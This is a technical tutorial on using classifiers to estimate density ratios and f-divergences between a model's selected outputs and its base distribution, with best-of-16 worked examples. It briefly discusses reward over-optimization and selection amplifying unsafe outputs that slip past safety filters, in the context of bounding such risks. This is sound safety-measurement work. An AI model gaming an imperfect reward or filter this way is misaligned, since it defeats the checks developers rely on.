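# Estimating density ratios with classifiers to compare a selected distribution with its base

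## Selected outputs, their base distribution and the density ratio between them

The density ratio of two probability distributions is how many times more likely an outcome is under one than under the other. Statisticians use it to correct for biased samples and to measure how much two sources of data differ. It also applies when AI developers select a model's outputs, whether by discarding some, keeping the best of several, or training the model further to produce more of what they want. Selection makes some outputs more common and others rarer. Because the scores and filters behind it are imperfect, the outputs that become more common can include bad ones that the original model almost never produced. The density ratio measures the change for each output, and a divergence, which is an average over the ratio, measures the overall change. If the two probabilities can't be computed, a classifier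 trained to distinguish selected outputs from unselected ones can estimate their ratio from samples.

The base distribution q is the distribution of outputs before selection, and the selected distribution p is the distribution afterwards. The density ratio is r(x) = p(x)/q(x). An output with r = 3 is three times as likely after selection as before, and one with r = 0 no longer occurs. For a language model, x is a whole response to a fixed prompt, or the prompt and response together if the comparison covers many prompts.

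### What selection does to the ratio

A filter gives the simplest ratio. If 20% of base outputs pass, each output that passes becomes five times as common and the rest are removed, so r is either 5 or 0. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) treats the outputs that pass a safety filter as a new base distribution, from which a second stage of selection starts.

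The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, is also a filter. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10% (or 1%, or some other share), as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains. No action can then become more than 10 times as common as it was in the base distribution (or 100 times, for the top 1%). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that this limit also holds for an action that straddles the cutoff.

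Training on a reward gives a smoother ratio. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of fine-tuning a language model toward outputs people prefer, the objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model (defined below). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the distribution that maximizes this objective, for which r(x) = exp(reward(x)/β)/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Increasing the reward by β multiplies the ratio by e. A real training run only approaches this optimum, so the formula does not give the ratio of any particular fine-tuned model. The definitions also cover a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, in which case x can be a state the agent reaches together with the action it takes.

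In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes few resources and often works, within limits. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a learned reward model to score the outputs. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the score kept rising.

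### Why the ratio limits rare bad outputs

Let c(x) be the cost of an output. Its average after selection is

E_p[c] = Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) r(x) c(x) = E_q[r c],

so the ratio turns an average over selected outputs into a weighted average over base outputs. This requires q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0. Choosing among the base model's own samples guarantees that. An editor who rewrites them can break it, and then r is infinite somewhere.

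Suppose that costs are never negative and that r never exceeds some number M. Then E_p[c] ≤ M E_q[c], which is how a quantilizer working from the top 10% comes to cost, on average, no more than ten times what its base distribution costs. Setting c to 1 on a set B of bad outputs and to 0 elsewhere gives

p(B) ≤ M q(B).

Such a limit is useful because q(B) is often small but not zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several language models on 313 harmful queries. Only a small portion of the queries drew a harmful response when each model answered once, always choosing the likeliest next token. This portion rose steadily for every model with repeated sampling, up to 10,000 times per query.

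M is awkward to rely on, though. A single output with an extreme ratio sets it, and a finite sample need not contain that output. Divergences average over the ratio instead. An f-divergence is E_q[f(r)] for some convex function f with f(1) = 0, so that it is zero when p and q coincide. Four of them recur:

- KL divergence is KL(p‖q) = E_p[ln r], the average log-ratio among selected outputs, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).
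- χ² divergence is E_q[(r − 1)²], which equals E_p[r] − 1.
- Total variation is ½ E_q|r − 1|, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event.
- Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the equal mixture of p and q; it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

χ² leads to a bound on p(B) quite directly. Since r averages 1 under q, the difference p(B) − q(B) is the covariance, under q, between r and the indicator of B (1 for a bad output, 0 for any other). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which here are √χ² and √(q(B)(1 − q(B))). Hence

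p(B) ≤ q(B) + √(χ² q(B)(1 − q(B))).

Wachi and colleagues prove this for unsafe outputs that pass a safety filter. They stress that the bound limits only the increase in the probability of such outputs. When χ² is zero, p(B) still equals q(B), so unsafe outputs that the filter missed remain as likely as before. No tighter bound is possible using χ² and q(B) alone. De Bock (2026), in *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence*, solves the two-outcome case exactly and thereby shows that some distribution reaches the bound whenever the bound is below 1.

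A bound on KL limits the probability of rare events much less tightly than a bound on χ² does. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) splits KL into three parts. One is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up bad with probabilities p(B) and q(B). The others measure how the mix of outputs changes within B and outside it, each weighted by its probability under p. No part is negative, so the coin-flip part cannot exceed the total. This limits p(B), but only loosely. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 10% takes a KL of only about 1.06 nats, but a χ² of about 10,000.

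This also matters for training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty yet be no more useful than the base model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee on the true reward from a χ² penalty instead.

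These are all worst-case limits, and none depends on which outputs are bad. Selection may well make B rarer, but we can't tell from a divergence whether it does.

### The best-of-16 example

Best-of-n has the great convenience that the true ratio is known, so it can serve as a test case for any method of estimation. Take n = 16, and suppose that the score varies continuously, so that no two draws ever tie. Let u be an output's base quantile, the share of base outputs that score lower. Under q, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile falls below u only if all 16 draws fall below u, which happens with probability u^16. Differentiating gives the density of u under p, and its density under q is 1, so

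r = 16u^15.

Selection depends only on the score, so this is also the density ratio for the output itself. The ratio r reaches its maximum, M = 16, at the highest score. An output with the median score is 2,048 times rarer after selection. The ratio crosses 1 at u = 0.831, so the top 16.9% of base outputs become more common, and they make up 94.8% of the selected outputs.

The divergences follow by integration. Under p, ln u averages −1/16, so KL = ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.835 nats. The integral of (16u^15)² is 256/31, so χ² = 256/31 − 1 = 7.26. Total variation is the difference between the two shares above, 94.8% and 16.9%, or 0.779. Numerical integration gives a JS of about 0.42 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists formulas for any n, including (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for χ².

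Total variation determines the best accuracy a classifier can achieve. With equal numbers of selected and base outputs, that accuracy is (1 + 0.779)/2, or 89.0%. The classifier that achieves it labels an output "selected" when u is above 0.831, and it correctly labels about 94.8% of the selected outputs and 83.1% of the base ones.

Suppose bad outputs make up 0.1% of the base distribution. Each row of the table gives the highest share they could have after selection if we know only the one number in that row.

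| Known quantity | Value in best-of-16 | Highest possible p(B) if q(B) = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio M | 16 | 1.6% |
| χ² | 7.26 | 8.6% |
| KL | 1.835 nats | 36% |
| Total variation | 0.779 | 78% |
| JS | 0.42 nats | 80% |

The true worst case is 1.59%, which occurs when the bad outputs are the ones with the highest scores. The bound from M is nearly exact here, the χ² bound is about five times too high, and total variation and JS are nearly useless for this purpose, even if they describe the overall shift well. Sixteen draws is also mild selection. Wachi and colleagues calculate the same worst case for larger n. If 1% of base outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe one, best-of-100 returns an unsafe output 63% of the time, and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time.

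KL also depends on direction. For the same pair, KL(q‖p) is 15 − ln 16, or 12.2 nats, because selection almost eliminates low-scoring outputs that the base model often produces. KL means KL(p‖q) unless stated otherwise.

The assumption about ties matters. Much earlier work took ln n − (n − 1)/n to be the exact KL of best-of-n, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time, and the KL is just under 0.693 nats, not the 1.835 given by the formula. The true KL stays below 0.693 as n grows, while the formula's value increases without limit.

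The discrepancy is tiny for long responses, as long as different responses get different scores. Beirami and colleagues bound it by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If n = 16 and no response has a probability above one in a million, the discrepancy is less than 0.0005 nats.

### When the densities are available and when they are not

You don't need a classifier if you can compute p(x) and q(x) directly, which is often possible with language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. Running the same response through both models and subtracting ln q(x) from ln p(x) gives ln r. The average of ln r over samples from p estimates KL, and Lambert gives code for this in about a dozen lines.

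Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative even though KL never is. At each step, they replace the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. Reichherzer and colleagues also need access to next-token distributions to estimate how often a fine-tuned model fails. They note that developers have this access, as do auditors of models whose weights are public.

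We can't compute r for best-of-16 directly from token probabilities, because no model generates from the best-of-16 distribution token by token. But we know the selection rule, so we can estimate u by scoring a large sample of base outputs, then compute r from u.

A classifier is needed only when samples are available but their densities are not. For example, an outside tester may have access to a model only through an interface that returns text without log-probabilities. Even with better access, the probability of an answer is hard to compute if the model first reasons in text that the user never sees. That probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to the answer, and there are far too many to enumerate. And when people choose by hand which outputs to publish or keep as training data, their choices follow no formula that anyone could evaluate.

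Laidlaw and colleagues compare agents' policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the states it reaches and the actions it takes there, with later steps weighted less. The policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. But how often the agent reaches that state also depends on how the environment responds, such as the traffic and pandemic simulations in their experiments, which makes the divergence between two policies hard to compute directly. So they trained a discriminator (a classifier) on the states and actions from the two policies and used it to approximate the divergence.

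## How a classifier's odds give a density ratio

Put selected and base outputs into one pool, label each with its source, and let π be the share that came from p. For an output x drawn at random from the pool, the probability that it came from p is, by Bayes' rule,

D(x) = π p(x) / [π p(x) + (1 − π) q(x)].

The probability that it came from q, 1 − D(x), has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels it, and rearranging gives

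r(x) = [(1 − π)/π] × D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

The first factor is the prior odds of q to p, before anyone looks at x. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, in *Density Ratio Estimation*, estimate these odds by dividing the number of base samples by the number of selected ones. The second factor is the odds that x came from p. With equal numbers of samples, the prior odds are 1, and an output with D(x) = 0.8 is four times as likely after selection as before. Using the formula requires knowing D(x), but not p(x) or q(x).

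### Why training finds this probability

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. It charges −ln D(x) for a selected output and −ln(1 − D(x)) for a base output. With balanced classes, the average charge is half the sum over all x of

−p(x) ln D(x) − q(x) ln(1 − D(x)).

If the classifier can represent any function at all, we can minimize this separately at each x. The derivative with respect to D is −p/D + q/(1 − D), which is zero at

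D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

and the second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. The odds there are p/q. The logarithm of the odds, called the logit, is therefore ln r(x). Most neural classifiers compute the logit first and then convert it to a probability, so ln r comes straight out of the network.

Losses other than the logistic loss also work. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation*, applies the same pointwise argument to squared error. If a function is fitted to the target 1 on selected outputs and −1 on base outputs, the best fit is (p − q)/(p + q), from which r is just as easy to compute.

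For a model at the exact optimum of KL-penalized training, where r = exp(reward/β)/Z, the ideal logit is reward/β − ln Z. The classifier then has to learn the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. This suggests why a ratio can be easier to estimate than the two densities. A distribution over English paragraphs is very complicated, but if selection depended on one score, r depends on that score too. In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) give the extreme case where p = q, so the ratio is 1 even though both densities may be very irregular. They still consider it an open question whether estimating ratios is better in general.

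### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts and draw selected and base outputs on the same ones, with the same number of outputs per prompt. Use the same system prompt, length limit and sampling settings for both, except where the selection itself changes them.
2. Label the selected outputs 1 and the base outputs 0. Give the classifier the prompt along with the response, because a response that is typical for one prompt can be strange for another.
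3. Split the data into training, validation and test sets by prompt, so that the test covers prompts that are new to the classifier.
4. Train with the logistic loss, and use the validation set to decide when to stop and which settings to keep. Sugiyama and colleagues compare settings by their error rate. The validation loss is a better guide here, because error rate treats D = 0.51 and D = 0.99 as the same answer.
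5. Multiply the odds by the number of base samples over the number of selected samples. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, describe an alternative, which is to weight each class's loss by the inverse of its share during training. The odds then need no correction, and applying both would correct twice.
6. Compute ratios on the test set only, where the classifier can't have memorized the labels.

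Two checks are easy to run on the test set. The first is that the estimated ratio should average close to 1 over base outputs, because the true ratio averages 1. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), which uses classifiers in this way on simulated data, rescales the estimate so that it averages 1. The second check, which that paper also lists, is "reweighting closure", meaning that base outputs weighted by their estimated ratios should reproduce the averages of the selected outputs, such as their average length or score. An estimate of r = 1 everywhere would pass the first check but fail the second if selection changed those averages.

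Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, carried out the sampling and training steps on real text, but to identify models rather than estimate ratios. They collected 11,000 outputs per model, then fine-tuned an existing text-embedding model as the classifier on 10,000 of them and held out the other 1,000. The classifier distinguished outputs of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, from those of its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. Since the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation)/2, the total variation between the two sets of outputs must be at least about 0.94, allowing for sampling error.

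### Differences that selection did not cause

The classifier's odds reflect every difference between the two samples, whatever its origin. Suppose the prompts differ. The ratio for a prompt and response together is the ratio for the prompt times the ratio for the response given the prompt. If a prompt is three times as common in the selected sample, every response to it gets a ratio three times too high. Using the same prompts sets the first factor to 1. (A filter that rejects every response to some prompts does change the mix of prompts. Whether that belongs in r depends on whether the question is about the stream of outputs as a whole or about responses to a given prompt.)

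Length and formatting need more judgement. If a reward model scores long answers higher, best-of-n makes answers longer, and the ratio should include that effect. But if someone capped the base outputs at 500 tokens and the selected ones at 1,000, the classifier will also detect the difference in caps, which has nothing to do with selection. The worst artefacts identify every output in one sample. If a script stripped the final line break from only the selected outputs, the correct classifier output is D = 1 for all of them, and the estimated ratio is infinite regardless of how selection changed the outputs.

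A classifier can detect this kind of leak from very little text. Sun and colleagues got around 50% accuracy from just the first token of a response, in tasks with four or five candidate models. Removing obvious cues also helps only a little. With four instruction-tuned models, their classifier identified the source of a response 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 93.0% when they asked the models for one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without markdown or lists.

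They were much less successful at telling apart different ways of sampling from one model. The best result was 59.6%, for distinguishing always taking the most likely token from ordinary random sampling. This low figure doesn't make it safe to mix sampling settings. Always taking the most likely token gives one fixed response per prompt, which random sampling will seldom reproduce if the response is long, so the true ratio is extreme even though this classifier barely separated the two.

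A direct test for leaks is to run the whole pipeline with the selection step turned off, so that both samples come from the base model. A classifier trained on them should do no better than chance on the test set. If it does better, something other than selection separates the samples.

In best-of-16 sampling, the 15 rejected outputs in each group don't work as a base sample, because without the best output they aren't draws from q. Their density at base quantile u is (16/15)(1 − u^15), so a perfect classifier comparing selected with rejected outputs would give a ratio of 15u^15/(1 − u^15). This is 12.9 at the 95th percentile, where the correct ratio is 7.4, and infinite at the top. A valid base sample can come from fresh draws from q or from picking one of the 16 outputs at random before looking at the scores.

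### The ideal classifier for best-of-16

With equal numbers of selected and base outputs, r = 16u^15 gives the following values for a perfect classifier.

| Base percentile of the score | r | D | Logit (ln r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −7.62 |
| 75th | 0.21 | 0.18 | −1.54 |
| 83.1th | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95th | 7.4 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 99th | 13.8 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Highest score | 16 | 0.94 | 2.77 |

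Under best-of-16, D never exceeds 16/17, or about 0.94, even for the best output the model can produce. A classifier probability of 0.99 therefore implies a ratio of 99, which best-of-16 can't produce. If the selection process is unknown, we have no such ceiling to check the classifier against.

With four base outputs for every selected one, the same perfect classifier would give D = 0.65 at the 95th percentile. The odds are then 1.85, and multiplying them by 4 recovers the density ratio of 7.4. Without this multiplication, every estimated ratio would be a quarter of its true value.

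The logit here is ln 16 + 15 ln u, which is linear in ln u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the same form by starting from the reward. If the reward is linear in ln u, KL-penalized training and best-of-n give exactly the same distribution. Logistic regression models the logit as a weighted sum of features, so in this example it would need only one, ln u. A classifier that reads raw text must instead work out from the words how the response would score and where that score ranks among base responses to the same prompt.

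### Which loss to use

Converting D to r magnifies errors when D is close to 1. At the 95th percentile in best-of-16, raising D by 0.01 raises the estimated ratio from 7.4 to 8.2. At the highest score, the same change raises it from 16 to 19.5. A classifier with a low loss might therefore still give very inaccurate ratios.

Menon and Ong show that the loss does control the error in the ratio, in a precise sense. A loss is strictly proper if its average is lowest when the classifier reports the true probability, and only then. The logistic loss, squared error and the exponential loss used in boosting all qualify. For each such loss (given a mild smoothness condition) there is a convex function φ for which the classifier's excess loss, compared with the best possible, equals half the average under q of

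φ(r) − φ(r̂) − φ′(r̂)(r − r̂),

where r̂ is the estimated ratio. This expression is a Bregman divergence. It is the height of φ at the true ratio above the tangent line drawn at the estimate, and it is zero only when the two ratios agree. For the logistic loss, φ(r) = r ln r − (1 + r) ln(1 + r).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, every strictly proper loss leads to the true ratio. Otherwise, the losses differ in which errors they penalize most. For small errors, the divergence is about ½φ″(r)(r̂ − r)², so φ″(r) is the weight on errors at ratio r.

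The same framework covers two methods that fit r̂ directly and aren't formulated as classification. KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, maximizes the average of ln r̂ over selected samples while keeping the average of r̂ over base samples at 1. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimizes the average squared error E_q[(r̂ − r)²]. This doesn't require knowing r, because expanding the square gives E_q[r̂²] − 2E_p[r̂] plus a constant, and both averages can be estimated from samples. Menon and Ong show that each method amounts to training a classifier with an unusual proper loss.

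| Loss | Weight φ″(r), up to a constant | Weight at r = 0.1 relative to r = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (boosting) | 1/r^1.5 | 638 |
| Logistic | 1/(r(1 + r)) | 567 |
| Squared error on labels | 1/(1 + r)³ | 447 |
| KLIEP | 1/r | 74 |
| LSIF | 1 | 1 |

The standard classification losses thus penalize a given absolute error far more when the ratio is small than when it is large. This can be the wrong priority, because the outputs of interest are often those that selection made much more common. But the table compares absolute errors, and an error of 0.05 is 50% of the ratio at r = 0.1 and only 0.7% at r = 7.4. For an error of a given percentage, the logistic weight is r/(1 + r), which increases with r, so the logistic loss penalizes a 10% error nearly ten times as much at r = 7.4 as at r = 0.1.

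*Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) starts from a desired weight and derives the loss that produces it. One of the new losses has the weight e^(2r), which prioritizes large ratios. Zellinger tested it on 484 tasks with 9,174 neural networks, trained on product reviews, motion-sensor readings and images. In each task, the networks had labelled data from one domain, such as book reviews, and had to work on another, such as electronics reviews, without labels from it. Zellinger used the estimated ratio between the domains to reweight the labelled data, then used the reweighted data to choose among networks with different settings or to combine them.

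The new loss was among the best in 56% of the comparisons, against 23% for a kernel version of least squares, 17% for the boosting loss and 13% for the logistic loss. The differences in accuracy were modest. The largest average gain over the logistic loss was on product reviews, where combining networks gave 78.9% accuracy with the new loss and 77.4% with the logistic loss. On the images, all the losses performed about the same. The new loss also gave flatter estimates in a small example, which is a drawback for measuring the ratio itself. On best-of-16, the new loss would give the highest score about ten trillion times the weight it gives scores where r = 1, so a few top outputs would determine the fit.

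Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, found something close to the opposite. They simulated data with known ratios, trained on 2,000 observations at a time and compared four losses. In the setting with the largest ratios, least squares generally did worst. With boosted trees, its root-mean-square error was 0.617, compared with 0.539 for the logistic loss, even though least squares is designed to minimize that error. They suggest this is because it overfits the large ratios. When nearly all the true ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, the choice of loss had no clear effect. They recommend the logistic loss, or one that gives large ratios even less weight, when the two distributions overlap poorly.

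The two results are compatible. Zellinger scored the ratios by how well they served as weights in a later task, using heavily smoothed kernel models, while Hines and Miles scored the ratios themselves, using flexible models that overfit more easily. Measuring how far selection has moved a language model's outputs is closer to the second situation, so the logistic loss is a sensible default. Least squares is still worth trying when χ² is the target, because χ² is an average over base outputs and least squares weights errors in r equally across them.

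Researchers have long disagreed about whether to prefer the direct methods. Sugiyama and colleagues report that, for large samples, logistic regression has the lowest variance within a broad class of estimators if its model of the logit is correct. They expect the model to be incorrect in practice, and in that case they recommend matching the ratio directly. Menon and Ong's tests show little advantage from direct matching. They reweighted 3,000 book reviews to train a model for judging electronics reviews, and measured how often the model ranked a negative review above a positive one. The rate was 15.8% without reweighting, 15.0% with either KLIEP or LSIF, and 13.2% with the logistic loss. The exponential loss raised it to 20.2%. Tomaselli and colleagues warn that neural classifiers need careful training and very large samples, and they describe least squares with kernels as an alternative.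 For text, however, classifiers have the considerable advantage that they can start from a pretrained language model.

### Where the method came from

Sugiyama and colleagues explain that estimating two densities separately and then dividing them is unreliable with many variables, because dividing by an estimate magnifies its error. Statisticians avoided this by modeling the ratio itself. Jing Qin (1998) did so with logistic regression in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and Cheng and Chu (2004) developed the approach further. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer brought it to machine learning in 2007, to correct for training data that differ from the data a model will be used on.

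Sugiyama, Kanamori and their collaborators followed with KLIEP and LSIF within about two years. In 2012 Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed that logistic regression, KLIEP and LSIF all minimize Bregman divergences to the true ratio. Menon and Ong later extended this result to nearly every proper loss.

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen set out in full in 2012, uses the same identity to estimate the density of the data. It trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise whose density is known, then multiplies the estimated ratio by the noise density. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, groups noise-contrastive estimation with KLIEP, LSIF and the classification losses. Generative adversarial networks (2014) use the classifier to train a generator, which is rewarded for output that the classifier can't tell from real data. f-GAN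 extended the idea to f-divergences in general.

Logistic classification is still the predominant technique, according to *TokenRatio* (2026), which applies the Bregman family to training language models on human preferences. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) uses a discriminator to train a fast text generator to imitate a slower one. The method uses the log-ratio between the two models' distributions as a reward. Neither density is tractable, so it estimates the ratio as D/(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output.

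## From density ratios to f-divergences: plug-in estimates and lower bounds

The simplest way to estimate a divergence with a classifier is to put its estimated ratio r̂ for each output into the divergence formula as if it were the true ratio. For KL, this means averaging the logit, ln r̂, over selected outputs. This plug-in estimate is often accurate, but it can be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone. The same classifier and samples can also give a lower bound, which never exceeds the true divergence except through sampling error.

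### The variational form of an f-divergence

The lower bounds come from convex analysis. The convex conjugate of a function f is

f*(t) = sup over u of [tu − f(u)],

where sup (supremum) means the largest value that the bracket reaches or approaches. On a graph of f, the tangent with slope t crosses the vertical axis at −f*(t). A convex function never goes below its tangents, so

f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t)

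for every u and t, with equality when t is the slope of f at u.

Now take any function T that assigns a number to each output. At each x, set u = r(x) and t = T(x), then average over the base distribution. The left side becomes the divergence. On the right, E_q[rT] equals E_p[T], as it did for costs in the first section. Hence

D_f(p‖q) ≥ E_p[T] − E_q[f*(T)].

The right side consists of two averages that we can estimate from samples without knowing the densities. Any T gives a valid bound, and T(x) = f′(r(x)) makes it exact. The divergence therefore equals the supremum of the right side over all T, and this expression is called its variational form.

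Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, built an estimation method on this. They choose T from some class of functions so as to maximize the sample version of the bound. The inequality holds for any class, but it can be exact only if the class contains f′(r). (They write the ratio as q/p, so their formulas look different from those below.)

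The table gives the ingredients for four divergences. For the last column, we put r̂ in place of r in the optimal T.

| Divergence | f(r) | f*(t) | Optimal T | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | r ln r | e^(t − 1) | 1 + ln r | E_p[ln r̂] − E_q[r̂] + 1 |
| χ² | (r − 1)² | t + t²/4 | 2(r − 1) | 2E_p[r̂] − E_q[r̂²] − 1 |
| JS | ½[r ln r − (1 + r) ln((1 + r)/2)] | −½ ln(2 − e^(2t)) | ½ ln(2r/(1 + r)) | ln 2 − cross-entropy |
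| Total variation | half the distance from r to 1 | t, for t from −½ to ½ | ½ if r > 1, −½ if r < 1 | 2 × accuracy − 1 |

Maximizing the χ² bound is the same as least-squares importance fitting, and maximizing the JS bound is the same as minimizing the logistic loss. Training an ordinary classifier with logistic loss therefore also tightens the JS bound.

### Making T a neural network

Nguyen and colleagues used kernel functions for T, which makes the maximization a convex problem. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, used a neural network instead. A network's raw output V(x) can be any real number, whereas some conjugates are finite only for certain t. They therefore pass V through a final function whose values stay in the allowed range. For JS this function is ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−V)), which equals ln(2D) when V is a classifier's logit. (Their JS formula lacks the factor of ½ and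 so gives twice the JS defined here.)

Training then raises the bound by gradient ascent on batches from p and q. *f-GAN* takes p as the distribution of real data and q as the distribution of the generator's output, and trains the generator to lower the same bound. The original GAN objective is a special case of this one.

Nowozin and colleagues checked the method on a problem small enough to solve exactly, fitting a single Gaussian to a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. Their T was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. For KL, the bound reached 0.280, and the exact divergence of the best-fitting Gaussian was 0.283. For the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL in both directions, the bound reached 0.515 and the exact value was 0.571. So a small network can come close in one dimension, but the shortfall still varied from 1% to 10%.

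### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

KL has a second lower bound, which Donsker and Varadhan found while studying the probabilities of rare events:

KL(p‖q) ≥ E_p[T] − ln E_q[e^T].

Birrell, Katsoulakis and Pantazis (2020), in *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation*, derive the Donsker–Varadhan formula from the variational form. Subtracting a constant ν from T changes the KL bound to E_p[T] − ν − E_q[e^(T − ν − 1)]. Setting ν = ln E_q[e^T] − 1 maximizes this bound and gives the formula.

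With T = ln r̂, the two KL bounds are

- Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ): E_p[ln r̂] − E_q[r̂] + 1
- Donsker–Varadhan (DV): E_p[ln r̂] − ln E_q[r̂].

For the same r̂, DV is always at least as high as the other bound, because −ln y ≥ 1 − y for every positive y. *Tighter Variational Representations of f-Divergences via Restriction to Probability Measures* (2012) makes this point and extends the improvement to other f-divergences.

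DV is also a plug-in estimate with one correction. If we first divide r̂ by its average over base outputs, so that it averages 1 as a true density ratio must, the plug-in average of ln r̂ equals the DV value. Without this rescaling, the estimate can be too high or too low, but rescaling makes it a lower bound when the averages are exact.

Let q̃ = q r̂/E_q[r̂] be the base distribution reweighted by the estimated ratio. The DV value is then KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖q̃), so it falls short of the true divergence by KL(p‖q̃). This shortfall is small when reweighting the base outputs nearly reproduces the selected distribution.

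### Best-of-16 with distorted logits

Suppose that a classifier ranks outputs perfectly but gets the scale of its logits wrong, so that ln r̂ = a ln r. If a is above 1, it is overconfident, and its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. If a is below 1, it is underconfident. In the best-of-16 example, r = 16u^15, where u is uniform under q, and we can compute everything exactly:

- E_p[ln r̂] = a × 1.835
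- E_q[r̂] = 16^a/(15a + 1).

For a = 1.5, the plug-in estimate is 2.75 and r̂ averages 64/23.5 = 2.72 over base outputs. NWJ is then 2.75 − 2.72 + 1 = 1.03, and DV is 2.75 − ln 2.72 = 1.75. The table adds other distortions, including a ratio that is too small by a factor of four, which happens if there are four base outputs for every selected one and the estimate isn't corrected for the imbalance.

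| Estimated ratio r̂ | Average of r̂ over base outputs | Plug-in KL | NWJ | DV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r^0.5 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| r (correct) | 1 | 1.835 | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| r^1.5 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 1.03 | 1.75 |
| r² | 8.26 | 3.67 | −3.59 | 1.56 |
| r/4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.835 |

The plug-in estimate is half the true value in the first row and twice it in the fourth. Both bounds stay at or below 1.835, but NWJ can be too loose to be useful. Its value of −3.59 is valid as a lower bound and adds no information, because we already know the quantity is never negative.

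DV's shortfall is much smaller here, and its formula shows why. Reweighting the base distribution by r^1.5 gives a density proportional to u^22.5, which is what best-of-23.5 would produce if n could be a fraction. This is close to best-of-16, with a KL of only 0.08 nats between them.

Birrell and colleagues go a step further and optimize over the scale of T as well as the constant. Their bound is the largest value of

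η E_p[T] − ln E_q[e^(ηT)]

over all numbers η. Finding it takes a one-dimensional numerical search. If ln r̂ = a ln r, the search arrives at η = 1/a, which undoes the distortion and gives 1.835 for every a. Real classifiers are seldom wrong in so tidy a way, and one multiplier can't repair a logit that is too high for some outputs and too low for others.

Distortion does more damage to χ², because χ² gives large ratios more weight. The true value is 7.26. With r^1.5, the plug-in estimate E_q[(r̂ − 1)²] is 84.6, and with r^0.5 it is 1.06. The conjugate bound from the earlier table gives −36.8 and 3.45. Birrell and colleagues again do better by optimizing over both scale and constant, which for χ² has a closed form:

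χ² ≥ (E_p[T] − E_q[T])² / Var_q[T].

With T = r̂, this inequality gives 6.98 for r^1.5 and 6.52 for r^0.5. If T is 1 on bad outputs and 0 elsewhere, rearranging it gives the χ² limit on p(B) from the first section.

### Accuracy and guarantees

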